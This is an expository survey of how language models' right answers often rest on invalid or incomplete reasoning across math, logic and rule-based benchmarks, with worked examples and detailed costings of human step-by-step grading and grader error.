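*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the other three systems, MerLean solved four of the ten problems, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize solved none. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean runs on GPT-6 Astra and a related model, yet it solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. This suggests that extra software around a model can hurt as well as help, although one run on ten problems is weak evidence.

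The scoring also changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect solution could now receive a negative mark, while a blank or openly partial solution received zero. Siege left five problems blank, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. The referees marked exposition and attribution separately, so a proof could count as correct and still be hard to follow. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average marks for exposition.

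These results show that the best systems of late 2026 can write complete arguments that specialists accept, on problems far harder than those Guo and colleagues used. They don't measure the gap between answers and reasoning, because First Proof has no separate score for answers.

Another test asks models to prove false statements. Any such proof must contain a wrong step, so nobody has to read it to know that the reasoning is bad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers the recent work of the MathArena project, found that models often "prove" false statements. GPT-5.5 was the only one to do well, scoring 72%. The same models did well on difficult proof competitions, so a model can be good at proving true statements and still argue convincingly for a false one.

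### What widens the gap

Difficulty accounts for much of the drop in scores. In the earlier formula, a harder problem lowers *a*, the chance of a sound solution, but may barely change *b*, the chance of a lucky one. If *b* stays at 5% while *a* falls from 90% to 5%, the false-positive share rises from 5% to 50%. Wang and colleagues' results across three problem sets fit this pattern, as do Guo and colleagues' IMO results. But those sets also differ in subject and in the kind of answer required.

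The IneqMath leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison because it lists some models twice, with the same problems and judges but different output limits. With 10,000 tokens, GPT-5 got 73 answers right, and 56 of those solutions (77%) passed every judge. With 30,000 tokens, it got 60 more answers right, but only 38 more solutions passed (63%). Eight models gained more than 25 points in answer accuracy from a higher limit, and for all eight, the additional right answers had sound solutions less often than the earlier ones. The problems that need longer outputs are probably the harder ones.

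Stronger models usually have a smaller gap, but being larger or better at finding answers is not enough to narrow it. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* found that answer accuracy rose steadily with model size while joint accuracy hardly rose. The comparison between small Qwen and large Llama models is consistent with this. How a model was trained to write mathematics seems to matter more than its size.

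Guessable answers also contribute to the gap, but random guessing explains little of it. A random guess is right on 16.7% of the relation problems in IneqMath and almost never on the bound problems. Blind guessing would therefore produce a larger drop on relation problems, but the average drop is 33.5 points there and 42.9 on bound problems. Models mostly benefit from educated guesses, such as setting all the variables equal, which often give the right answer on bound problems.

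The grader's convention can change the result as much as any of these. Grok 4 passed the judge for logical gaps on only 14.0% of the inequality problems, so its joint accuracy could be no higher. Its results on the other four judges imply that it would have scored between 22.5% and 57.0% without the gap judge, instead of 8.0%. GPT-5 would have scored between 53.5% and 66.5%, instead of 47.0%. Much of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how much each one writes down.

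### Comparisons that mislead

A drop in percentage points isn't a good measure of how often a model's right answers are unsound, because it also depends on how many answers the model got right. GPT-4o's score dropped 34.5 points on IneqMath and o1's dropped 54.5, but a larger share of GPT-4o's right answers were unsound (92%, against 87% for o1). GPT-4o's drop was smaller because it got only 37.5% of the answers right to begin with.

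False-positive shares from different studies aren't directly comparable either, as the differences in grading show.

| Study | Models | Who judged the steps | Does a missing step count as an error? | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Two open reasoning models | People | Yes | 50% |
| IneqMath | GPT-5 | Language models | Yes, if important | 29% |
| IneqMath | o1 | Language models | Yes, if important | 87% |
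| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models of 2026 | People and language models | No | 16% |

False positives are two-thirds lower in the last row than in the first, which dates from a year earlier. The models improved in that time, but the subject also changed from olympiad mathematics to physics, and the later study accepted omissions that the earlier one penalized. Nobody has applied one rule to both sets of solutions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better models.

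The prompts differed as well. Yeadon and colleagues told models to show every algebraic step, while the IneqMath prompt asked only for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". A model that shows every step will leave fewer gaps but make more statements that could be false.

First Proof's scores are even harder to compare with the others. Abouzaid and colleagues chose problems that several leading models had failed in preliminary tests, which lowers the scores. They also passed solutions with minor errors if a specialist could fix them without further review, which raises the scores above what a strict rule would give. Comparing rounds is also risky because the third round had new problems, new scoring and longer proofs (up to 12 pages instead of 8), and each round had only ten problems. At a true success rate of 70%, chance alone typically moves a score on ten problems by about 1.4 problems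 in either direction.

Even results on the same problems can measure different things. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system, Ansatz, on the ten problems of the third round, but a language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers. This is closer to measuring final-answer accuracy than to refereeing a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) requires complete proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at doctoral qualifying exam level. Its grader is a model trained on expert annotations, so its scores also depend on how well that model reproduces the experts' judgement.

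## How far scores fall on logic problems

Much of the disagreement over grading mathematical solutions is about what a writer may leave out, because a proof relies on background knowledge that the problem doesn't state. A formal logic problem states all its premises and uses fixed rules of inference, so each step is either valid or invalid, and for simple kinds of logic a program can decide which.

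The answers to logic problems are unusually easy to guess. Most tests ask whether a statement is true or false, and some add "unknown" as a third option.

### A right conclusion through an invalid step

Here is a small problem, invented for illustration:

> Fae is a cat. Every cat is a mammal. Every dog is a mammal. Every mammal is a vertebrate. Every vertebrate is an animal. Every dog is an animal. True or false: Fae is an animal.

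A sound deduction takes three steps: Fae is a mammal, so Fae is a vertebrate, so Fae is an animal. Suppose a model writes this instead:

> (1) Fae is a cat and every cat is a mammal, so Fae is a mammal.
>
> (2) Every dog is a mammal, so Fae is a dog.
>
> (3) Every dog is an animal, so Fae is an animal. True.

The answer is right. Step 1 is valid, and step 3 follows from step 2 and a premise. But step 2 is invalid because it reverses a rule. The premise is that all dogs are mammals, not that all mammals are dogs. The strict score is therefore 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

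The premises don't rule out a cat being a dog, so a grader who looked only for contradictions would pass step 2. To prove the step invalid, a program has to find one case in which every premise is true and Fae is not a dog. Fae either belongs or doesn't belong to each of five categories, so there are only 32 cases to try.

### What the tests of 2022 measured

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a test called PrOntoQA from problems like this one. A program generates the categories and rules, often with made-up words such as "wumpus" so that a model can't rely on facts about cats from its training. The sentences are simple enough for the program to translate a model's written steps back into logic and check them.

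PrOntoQA counts a proof as correct if the model's written steps include an unbroken path from the premises to the conclusion. It has four measures of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they allow on that path. "Strict" requires the same small steps as the reference proof. "Skip" lets the model leave out an intermediate conclusion, "broad" lets it combine two general rules into a new one, and "valid" allows both. The table applies these definitions to the Fae problem.

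| Written proof | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid | Every written step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, vertebrate, animal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Goes from "mammal" straight to "animal" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Starts by deriving "Every cat is a vertebrate" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Complete proof, plus a stray "So Fae is a dog" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

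So "strict proof accuracy" differs from the strict rule, because it fails two proofs that contain no errors and passes one that contains errors.

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and compared these measures with label accuracy, the share of true-or-false answers that were correct. Label accuracy correlated poorly with the strict and broad measures and better with the skip and valid measures. Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning and that the most permissive proof measure is the most appropriate.

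That is weak evidence against grading the steps, because two scores can rise and fall together while one stays well above the other. Choosing a proof measure because it agrees with the labels also assumes that the labels already measure reasoning. Some of the "correct" proofs contained stray invalid steps, which none of the four measures counts.

Only the largest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step problems with made-up words, about 93% of its steps were valid by the rules of the reference proofs and about 6% were invalid. When a proof failed, its first departure from the reference was usually a valid step in an unhelpful direction, after which the model often failed to return to the reference proof. The strict rule doesn't penalize such a detour, only the invalid steps that may follow it.

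*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) came closer to the strict rule in its definitions. It defines a step as a set of selected statements and an inference from them. A chain of steps is connected if every selected statement comes from the problem or an earlier inference. A connected chain is valid if every inference follows logically.

In a system built around this definition, one model selects statements by sentence number, which stops it from making up facts. Another draws the inference without seeing the question, so it can't work backwards from a likely answer.

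Their measure of "reasoning trace accuracy", however, gives partial credit. It divides the number of items that the model's chain shares with a reference proof by the number in either. The flawed Fae argument concludes "mammal", "dog" and "animal", while the reference concludes "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". Two conclusions out of four match, for a score of 50%. If the premises of each step must match too, only one step out of five does, for a score of 20%. A sound proof that took a different route from the reference would also lose points.

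A different test by Creswell and Shanahan shows more directly how little a written proof can contribute to an answer. They took true-or-false problems from ProofWriter and removed the facts, leaving only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. A model trained to write a proof and then an answer scored about 65% with the facts and 61% without them. The usual correction for guessing would have implied that this model reasoned soundly on 31% of the problems, but removing the facts lowered its score by only four points.

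The researchers' own system fell from 78% to 29.5%, mainly because it flagged 69.7% of the problems as ones it couldn't answer. Almost all the answers it gave were right, far more than chance would produce, so the rules probably contain clues to the answer.

Problems whose answer is "unknown" are harder to grade by their steps, because no chain of inferences proves the statement true or false. *LAMBADA* (2022) points out that these problems have no natural chain of thought. Its system combines a language model with a search that works backwards from the statement. On the deepest ProofWriter problems, with "unknown" among the possible answers, its label accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary step-by-step prompting. On the deepest PrOntoQA problems, where "unknown" is not a possible answer, the relative advantage was 37%.

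Under the strict rule, a model could make two valid inferences, stop and answer "unknown". If that answer happened to be right, the solution would get full credit, although failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. To exclude such cases, a grader would have to require evidence that the search was complete.

### Proofs in a language that fits in a prompt

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids guessable answers by asking for the proof itself. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or reconstruct missing parts. Most tasks use NDL, a formal language small enough to describe fully in a short prompt, whereas the proof checkers that mathematicians use have much larger languages. The problems consist of letters and logical symbols, so they require no factual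 recall, and a program decides whether each proof is correct.

The basic proof-writing task has 400 problems. Three-quarters of them involve at most three letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false. Each problem gives the model a conclusion to derive from the premises, if there are any.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored every proof with two checkers. An exact checker applies the rules of NDL as written, and a tolerant one repairs small mistakes and continues until it reaches a serious error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. The table shows some of the results for 24 models.

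| Model | Exact checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The choice of checker changed scores by 19 points on average. In one failed proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the rule for taking the left part to a premise of the form "P and Q and R" and obtained "P and Q". NDL groups the premise as "P and (Q and R)", so the left part is only P. The exact checker rejects the step, even though "P and Q" follows from the premise.

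The tolerant score is therefore closer to the strict rule, under which a step counts if it follows, whether or not the model named the correct rule for it. The score may still be slightly too low, because the checker rejects some proofs whose faults a reader could easily repair. The middle-ranking models gained most from the tolerance because they often had a workable plan but made slips carrying it out. The weakest models made deeper errors, and the strongest made few errors.

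ProofGrid separates models that score almost the same on answer-only tests. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek-V3.1 91.5%, a range of 3.9 points. On ProofGrid's proof-writing task with the tolerant checker, GPT-4.1 scores 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek-V3.1 49%, a range of 59 points.

Grading the steps only partly explains the wider range. The two tests also differ in subject, and ProofGrid requires a model to learn an unfamiliar notation from a prompt. No one can calculate a false-positive share for this task, because the model receives the conclusion in advance and has no answer to get right.

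The strongest models in the table have essentially solved the basic task, and newer models have since replaced them. Other parts of ProofGrid are much harder. On a later proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model could solve the hardest tasks at the time of the study.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject the same inference when given it alone. Even the best models did this, so a wrong step doesn't always mean that a model can't recognize the error. The model may lose track of which assumptions are in force, or accept a bad step because it leads towards the required conclusion. Similarly, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that models solved every intermediate milestone of mathematics problems separately but could not solve the whole problems.

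### Right verdicts with the wrong explanation

Another ProofGrid task has answers that a model can guess. The model must decide whether each of 300 proofs is valid, and half of them are. If it rejects a proof, it must also identify and classify the first error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report scores for the verdict alone and for the full task.

| Model | Verdict only | Full task | Share of right verdicts that lose credit |
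|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 2% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 73% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 55% |

More than half of GPT-4o's right verdicts came with a wrong diagnosis. Guessing is probably more common than that, because a model that accepts a correct proof doesn't have to explain why, so it gets full credit even if it guessed. Some models also gave one verdict far more often than the other. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of them.

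Some explanations contradicted the verdict they were supposed to support. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but where it was supposed to describe the error, it went through several steps, found nothing wrong and concluded that the proof was correct.

### Arguments in ordinary language

Logic problems in everyday prose are harder to check. *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collects ten models' solutions to exam-style logic questions and to questions that require facts from several passages. It is unrelated to Khalifa and colleagues' method, which is also called GRACE. The benchmark counts a step as faithful only if every claim in it appears in the supplied text or follows from it, so a true statement from outside the text counts as unfaithful.

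Many logic exam questions didn't suit this test because their answers aren't in the passage. Some, for instance, ask which new fact would weaken an argument. Pham and colleagues removed 65% of the questions from ReClor, a set based on graduate and law school admission tests, and 52% from LogiQA, a set based on civil service exams. In the remaining questions, the errors included reversed rules, like the one behind the conclusion that Fae is a dog, and conclusions stronger than the premises allow.

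Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, or 47.3% on the logic questions alone. These figures differ from the false-positive share, which is the proportion of right answers whose solutions contain a wrong step. In the earlier example of ten solutions, two of the three with a wrong step had the right answer (67%), but the false-positive share was 25%, because there were eight right answers in total.

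The 437 solutions in the test set aren't typical either. Pham and colleagues chose them because three model judges had disagreed about the steps, then had people label them. The 49.5% is good evidence that faulty arguments often reach the right answer, but it doesn't measure how common faulty arguments are among ordinary correct answers.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of right answers as the denominator. It tests decisions under written rules, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim or whether a basketball transaction complies with league rules. Each case has a list of the judgments that a full justification must contain. A language model extracts the assertions from a written solution, and a program compares them with the list.

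Across six models, answer accuracy averaged 69.4%. The average fell about 24 points, to 45.2%, when a response also needed a complete justification to count as right. On average, 40.2% of right answers had an incomplete justification. Zhao and colleagues call this share a "gap", though it is not the difference between the two scores.

A justification can be incomplete even if every step in it is correct, so the 40.2% isn't quite a false-positive share either. Suppose an insurer should reject a claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. The customer also missed a deadline but has a valid waiver. A model that rejects the claim because of the deadline has made an error. A model that cites only the lack of coverage has a sound argument for the right decision. It would pass the strict rule, but under the scoring behind the 40.2% it would apparently fail for not mentioning the waiver.

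The automatic labels probably also make the share too high. When people reviewed 360 responses, they found that the program had passed only 78.5% of the justifications they considered complete, while 92.7% of those it passed were complete. If the same rates applied to all the right answers, the true share would be about 29%, but this is a rough estimate because the reviewed responses were not a simple random sample.

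### Whether larger models have a larger gap

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* that the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy grows with model size. They suggested that larger models may know an answer without reasoning towards it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou disagree, saying that the gap shrinks for the largest and best models.

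Nguyen and colleagues used two question sets, CWQ and GrailQA, and tested questions that require at least two linked facts, such as who a certain singer's brother is. They matched each written step to a fact in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. The reasoning passed if the matched facts formed a connected path from the question's subject to the right answer. Their gap is the answer score minus the reasoning score, in percentage points. The table also shows the gap as a share of the answer score, which is roughly the proportion of right answers without acceptable reasoning.

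| Model | CWQ gap | As a share of answers | GrailQA gap | As a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.3 | 31% | 14.2 | 87% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1 | 40% | 11.7 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 13.0 | 32% | 16.7 | 89% |
| Vicuna 33B | 28.6 | 64% | 17.3 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.8 | 32% | 19.2 | 87% |
| ChatGPT | 12.7 | 26% | 19.5 | 82% |

These results don't show that the gap generally grows with model size. It rises fairly steadily with size on GrailQA, but on CWQ a mid-sized model has the largest gap and ChatGPT has the second-smallest. Most of the rise on GrailQA comes from larger models answering more questions correctly, which leaves more room for a gap in percentage points. As a share of correct answers, ChatGPT's gap is the smallest on both sets. The comparison also mixes five families of models with different training, and OpenAI never confirmed the size that Nguyen and colleagues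 assumed for ChatGPT.

The very high shares on GrailQA may partly reflect the method, which counts a true statement as an error if it matches nothing in Freebase. Two people checked the method on 100 ChatGPT responses and found it fairly accurate, but all 100 responses came from CWQ.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's result and that of Nguyen and colleagues could both be true, because they measured different things. Arkoudas and Batzoglou base their claim on the proof-checking task, which tests whether a model can diagnose someone else's proof. The gap there is between how often a model gives the right verdict and how often it also explains it. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model could recall facts and connect them, so knowing the answer from memory could help on their questions but not on abstract formulas.

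The results also conflict less than they seem to, since the best model in Nguyen and colleagues' data also had the lowest share of right answers without good reasoning. *RGDT-Bench* offers a cleaner comparison because it tests a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The share of right decisions with incomplete justifications fell from 76.7% to 48.8% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of a DeepSeek model, and from 36.7% to 28.9% between the two gpt-oss models. It barely changed between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, going from 25.4% to 24.8%.

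The smallest Qwen model did far better than a DeepSeek model nearly eight times its size, so size alone does not reliably predict performance. ProofGrid has an even clearer example in DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model and are the same size, although R1 had further training in reasoning. Half of V3's right verdicts came without a correct diagnosis, compared with 11% of R1's.

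## What it takes for people to grade every step

A program can grade ProofGrid's proofs because they are in a formal language, but models write most of their solutions in ordinary prose. Song and colleagues believed that no program could check the steps in the solutions they studied, so they had people read them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) notes that many researchers still rely on human experts to grade complex proofs, which limits how many proofs they can evaluate.

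Human grading is slow, and it is expensive if the graders have to be experts. Graders also make mistakes, which can change a score by several points.

### From recruitment to a final verdict

Researchers first have to find people who can do the job and teach them the rules. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that hired labellers marked 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions to MATH problems. For the main phase, each labeller had to pass a 30-question test by matching the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time. Each later round included 10 to 20 more test problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose quality fell too far. About a quarter of the solutions were left out of the final training set because they were tests or a labeller couldn't finish them.

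Yeadon and colleagues trained a much smaller group. The lead author recorded a video and graded nine solutions as worked examples. Six annotators then practised on 18 others, and two more recruits never finished the practice round. The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, so the researchers settled their rule on it during training.

The next job is to divide the solutions into steps. *ProcessBench* found that some solutions had a blank line after every short remark, while others packed several steps into one paragraph. It used a language model to insert new breaks and removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

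The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they were slower and less accurate on competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

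Many projects also have more than one person read each solution. *ProcessBench* started with three annotators per solution and added a fourth and fifth until three of them agreed. If no three agreed, the team discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of them. The published agreement rates imply about 11,900 readings for the 3,400 solutions that the team kept. If every discarded solution had five readings, the total was about 19,000, or 5.6 for each solution kept. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logic and science problems, also used three annotators per solution, with further checks if they disagreed, and discarded about 15%.

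Some teams let one person settle disputes instead. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator reviewed disagreements among 13 judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Including second readings, they averaged about 430 readings each, or 15 a day without a day off. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted. They passed any proof worth at least five points out of seven, which is more lenient than the strict rule.

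### The cost of reading everything

The reading time for an experiment is a simple product:

hours = problems × models × formats × readings × minutes per reading / 60

Song and colleagues graded 42,000 solutions, one for each combination of 600 problems, five models and fourteen formats. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long grading takes. The study recruited 195 American adults online and gave each of them 12 items based on GSM8K, nine solutions to grade and three problems to solve. The median participant took 37.8 minutes and earned $10, plus 10 cents for each correct item. That is about 3.2 minutes and $0.83 per item, before the bonus.

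At that rate, reading all 42,000 solutions once would take about 2,200 hours and cost $35,000. One person working 40 hours a week would need 55 weeks.

This figure is an estimate rather than a recorded total, and it is probably too high for the reading alone. Sun and colleagues' participants took longer to solve problems than to grade solutions, so the average overstates the time per graded solution. Song and colleagues' student graders also saw each problem in fourteen formats for every model they graded, and a familiar problem is quicker to check. But the estimate leaves out training, spot checks and disputes.

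Song and colleagues could have graded the steps of the short answers too, which would have added about 7% to their work. The 3,000 extra solutions would have taken roughly 160 hours and cost roughly $2,500 at the same rates.

Experts cost more because fewer people can do the work and they have better-paid alternatives. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that one company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions like those it gave to biology PhDs. This pay was for writing answers, so it is only a rough guide to the rate for grading them. The table applies both rates to the 42,000 solutions, still assuming 3.15 minutes per reading.

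| Readings of each solution | Hours | At $0.83 per reading | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | $35,000 | $220,000 |
| 2 | 4,400 | $70,000 | $440,000 |
| 3 | 6,600 | $105,000 | $660,000 |

Grading school arithmetic doesn't require a PhD, and problems that do need an expert take much longer than three minutes to grade. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each problem. Their four judges had backgrounds similar to those of the *Open Proof Corpus* graders. The judges practised on three problems from the previous year and wrote a marking scheme for each new problem, because the contest doesn't publish marking schemes. Two judges read each of the 264 solutions, for a total of 528 readings.

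If each reading took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the judges would have spent 176 hours, worth $17,600 at $100 an hour. Grading the 24 solutions from one DeepSeek model would account for $1,600 of that, compared with the 91 cents it cost to generate them.

*MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of faulty mathematics questions and answers, reports a total cost of about $50,000. The project employed 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers for two months, with two reviewers checking each label.

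### How often graders agree

The pilot by Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of annotators on just 18 solutions. The pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as agreement.

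Low agreement on the exact step matters less for the strict score, which depends only on whether there is an error. If three graders each find the first error in a different place, all three still mark the solution as failed. *ProcessBench* also needed the error's location, so it had to discard some solutions that all five annotators may have considered flawed. A project that needed only strict scores could have kept them.

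Graders agree less when a solution is flawed and when the problem is hard. Among the GSM8K solutions that *ProcessBench* kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the sound ones and 66.7% of the flawed ones. For Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%.

Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of those. They used this to estimate how often one judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, then the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

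0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives a *p* of about 5%. The same calculation with the 85.9% from the physics pilot gives about 8%.

Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that graders' mistakes are independent. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions couldn't prevent that. If an error is subtle enough for one expert to miss, another may well miss it too. When both miss it, they agree, so the formula overestimates their reliability.

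In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues lacked the resources to have people grade everything, and physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions (73.4%). Very few solutions had two human readings, since the annotators returned 204 annotations covering 198 solutions (some of which the researchers later excluded). Language models provided the second opinion, and they agreed with the physicists 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

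The hardest cases were solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24, so the result depends heavily on one careful reader. In the extreme case, if all 16 rulings were about whether an error existed and the author had decided every one the other way, the false-positive share would have been 5% instead of 16%.

### How often graders are right

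To measure accuracy instead of agreement, researchers need solutions whose flaws they already know. Sun and colleagues made some by damaging correct GSM8K solutions while keeping the right answer. They removed a premise from the problem, removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a language model write a circular argument. Participants graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as finding a flaw.

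They found the flaw in 74.5% of these solutions, compared with 80.3% of solutions that also had a wrong answer. They gave full marks to 83.1% of sound solutions and failed the rest. When an essential step was missing, they did little better than chance, although the instructions and examples covered such cases. This fits the trouble researchers have deciding what a solution may leave out.

These graders were members of the public, and experts would presumably do better with school arithmetic. It is harder to say how well they would grade olympiad proofs, because nobody can be sure of having found every flaw in a long proof.

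### Correcting a score for grading errors

Two rates describe how a grader's mistakes affect a score. Sensitivity, *d*, is the chance that the grader flags a solution that does contain an error. Specificity, *s*, is the chance that the grader passes a solution that contains none. If the true share of sound solutions is *r*, the graders pass a share

*q* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

The first term is the sound solutions that they rightly pass, and the second is the flawed ones that they miss. Solving for *r* gives

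*r* = (*q* + *d* − 1) / (*s* + *d* − 1)

Suppose 55% of a model's solutions are sound, and graders catch 80% of flawed solutions (sensitivity) and pass 95% of sound ones (specificity). The solutions they pass include sound ones making up 52.25% of the total (0.55 × 0.95) and flawed ones making up 9% (0.45 × 0.20), so the model appears to score 61.25%. Subtracting the 20% pass rate for flawed solutions and dividing by the difference between the two pass rates (0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75) recovers the true score, since (0.6125 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.55.

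Grading errors also shrink the observed differences between models. The observed score rises by only *s* + *d* − 1 points for each point of true accuracy, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points with these graders. With the rates Sun and colleagues measured (74.5% and 83.1%), it appears as 5.8 points. At those rates, a model with a true score of 90% would score 77%, and one with a true score of 20% would score 37%.

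For strong models on easy problems, specificity matters most. If 95% of a model's right answers have sound steps, graders with the same error rates as the public would flag about 20% of the right answers instead of 5%, and four out of five flags would be wrong. So a small false-positive share measured by hand may consist mostly of graders' mistakes, unless someone has rechecked the flagged solutions.

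The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *d* and *s*. Researchers can estimate both by mixing solutions with known verdicts into the ones people grade, like the test problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. But with 50 flawed test solutions, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. In the example above, this alone makes the corrected score uncertain by about ±7 points. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, in which case the estimate of *d* is too high.

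Extra readings reduce grading errors, but how much depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Every row of the table is calculated for the same graders as in the example, assuming that their mistakes are independent and the true score is 55%.

| Readings | A solution passes if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The grader passes it | 80% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Both pass it | 96% | 90% | 51% |
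| 2 | At least one passes it | 64% | 99.8% | 71% |
| 3 | At least two pass it | 90% | 99% | 59% |

With two readings of each solution, the score can change by 20 points depending on the rule for combining them. The trace error that Uesato and colleagues measured on GSM8K varied fourfold for the same reason. Taking the majority of three readings is safer, but it triples the cost and still leaves the score four points too high.

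### How many solutions are enough

Even with perfect graders, the score would have sampling error, because a different set of problems would give a somewhat different score. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. The table shows this margin for a score of 80%, and the time it takes to read every solution once at 3.15 minutes each.

| Solutions graded | Margin of error | Reading time |
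|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 5 hours |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 16 hours |
| 1,537 | ±2 points | 81 hours |
| 6,147 | ±1 point | 323 hours |

These hours cover one model in one format. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many solutions, so people can detect a 20-point gap between models with little grading, but separating two models that are 2 points apart would take impractically long. Correcting for grading errors widens the margin, from ±4.5 points to ±6 with the graders in the example.

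Several attempts at the same problem reduce the uncertainty in a score less than the same number of new problems. Balunovic and colleagues take four answers per question and count each one separately in their margin of error. For 30 questions and a score of 80%, this gives about ±7 points. If a model always succeeded or always failed on each question, the extra attempts would add no information about how it would do on other problems, and the margin would be ±14 points. Yeadon and colleagues avoid counting attempts as independent by grouping the three solutions to each question when they estimate uncertainty.

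Proof contests have so few problems that hand grading supports only coarse comparisons between models. Petrov and colleagues could separate the four best models from nearly all the others, but they couldn't rank the models within either group. *Beyond Benchmarks* says the MathArena project's proof tests can track the progress of the field as a whole but can't reliably compare individual models.

### Ways to grade less

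The easiest way to reduce the work is to stop reading at the first error, as the labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* did in the main phase. The strict score stays the same, and researchers lose only the information needed to calculate average step accuracy. How much work this saves depends on how many solutions are flawed and how early their first errors come. In *ProcessBench*, a large proportion of first errors came within the first few steps.

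Another option is to grade only solutions with a right answer, as Wang and colleagues did. This is enough to measure joint accuracy and the false-positive share but not reasoning accuracy, because it misses solutions with sound reasoning but a wrong answer. Such solutions are rare on problems with an exact answer. Yeadon and colleagues found none, and fewer than 1% of cases in *ProcessBench* were of this kind.

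Such solutions can be common on multiple-choice questions. In the test where GPT-3.5 usually reasoned correctly but rarely chose "Something else", graders who skipped the wrong answers would have missed most of the sound reasoning. Skipping wrong answers also saves less reading as models improve. It would cut the reading by 35% in the physics study, but by only 3% for a model that gets 97% of answers right. Graders who know that every answer they see is right may also read less critically.

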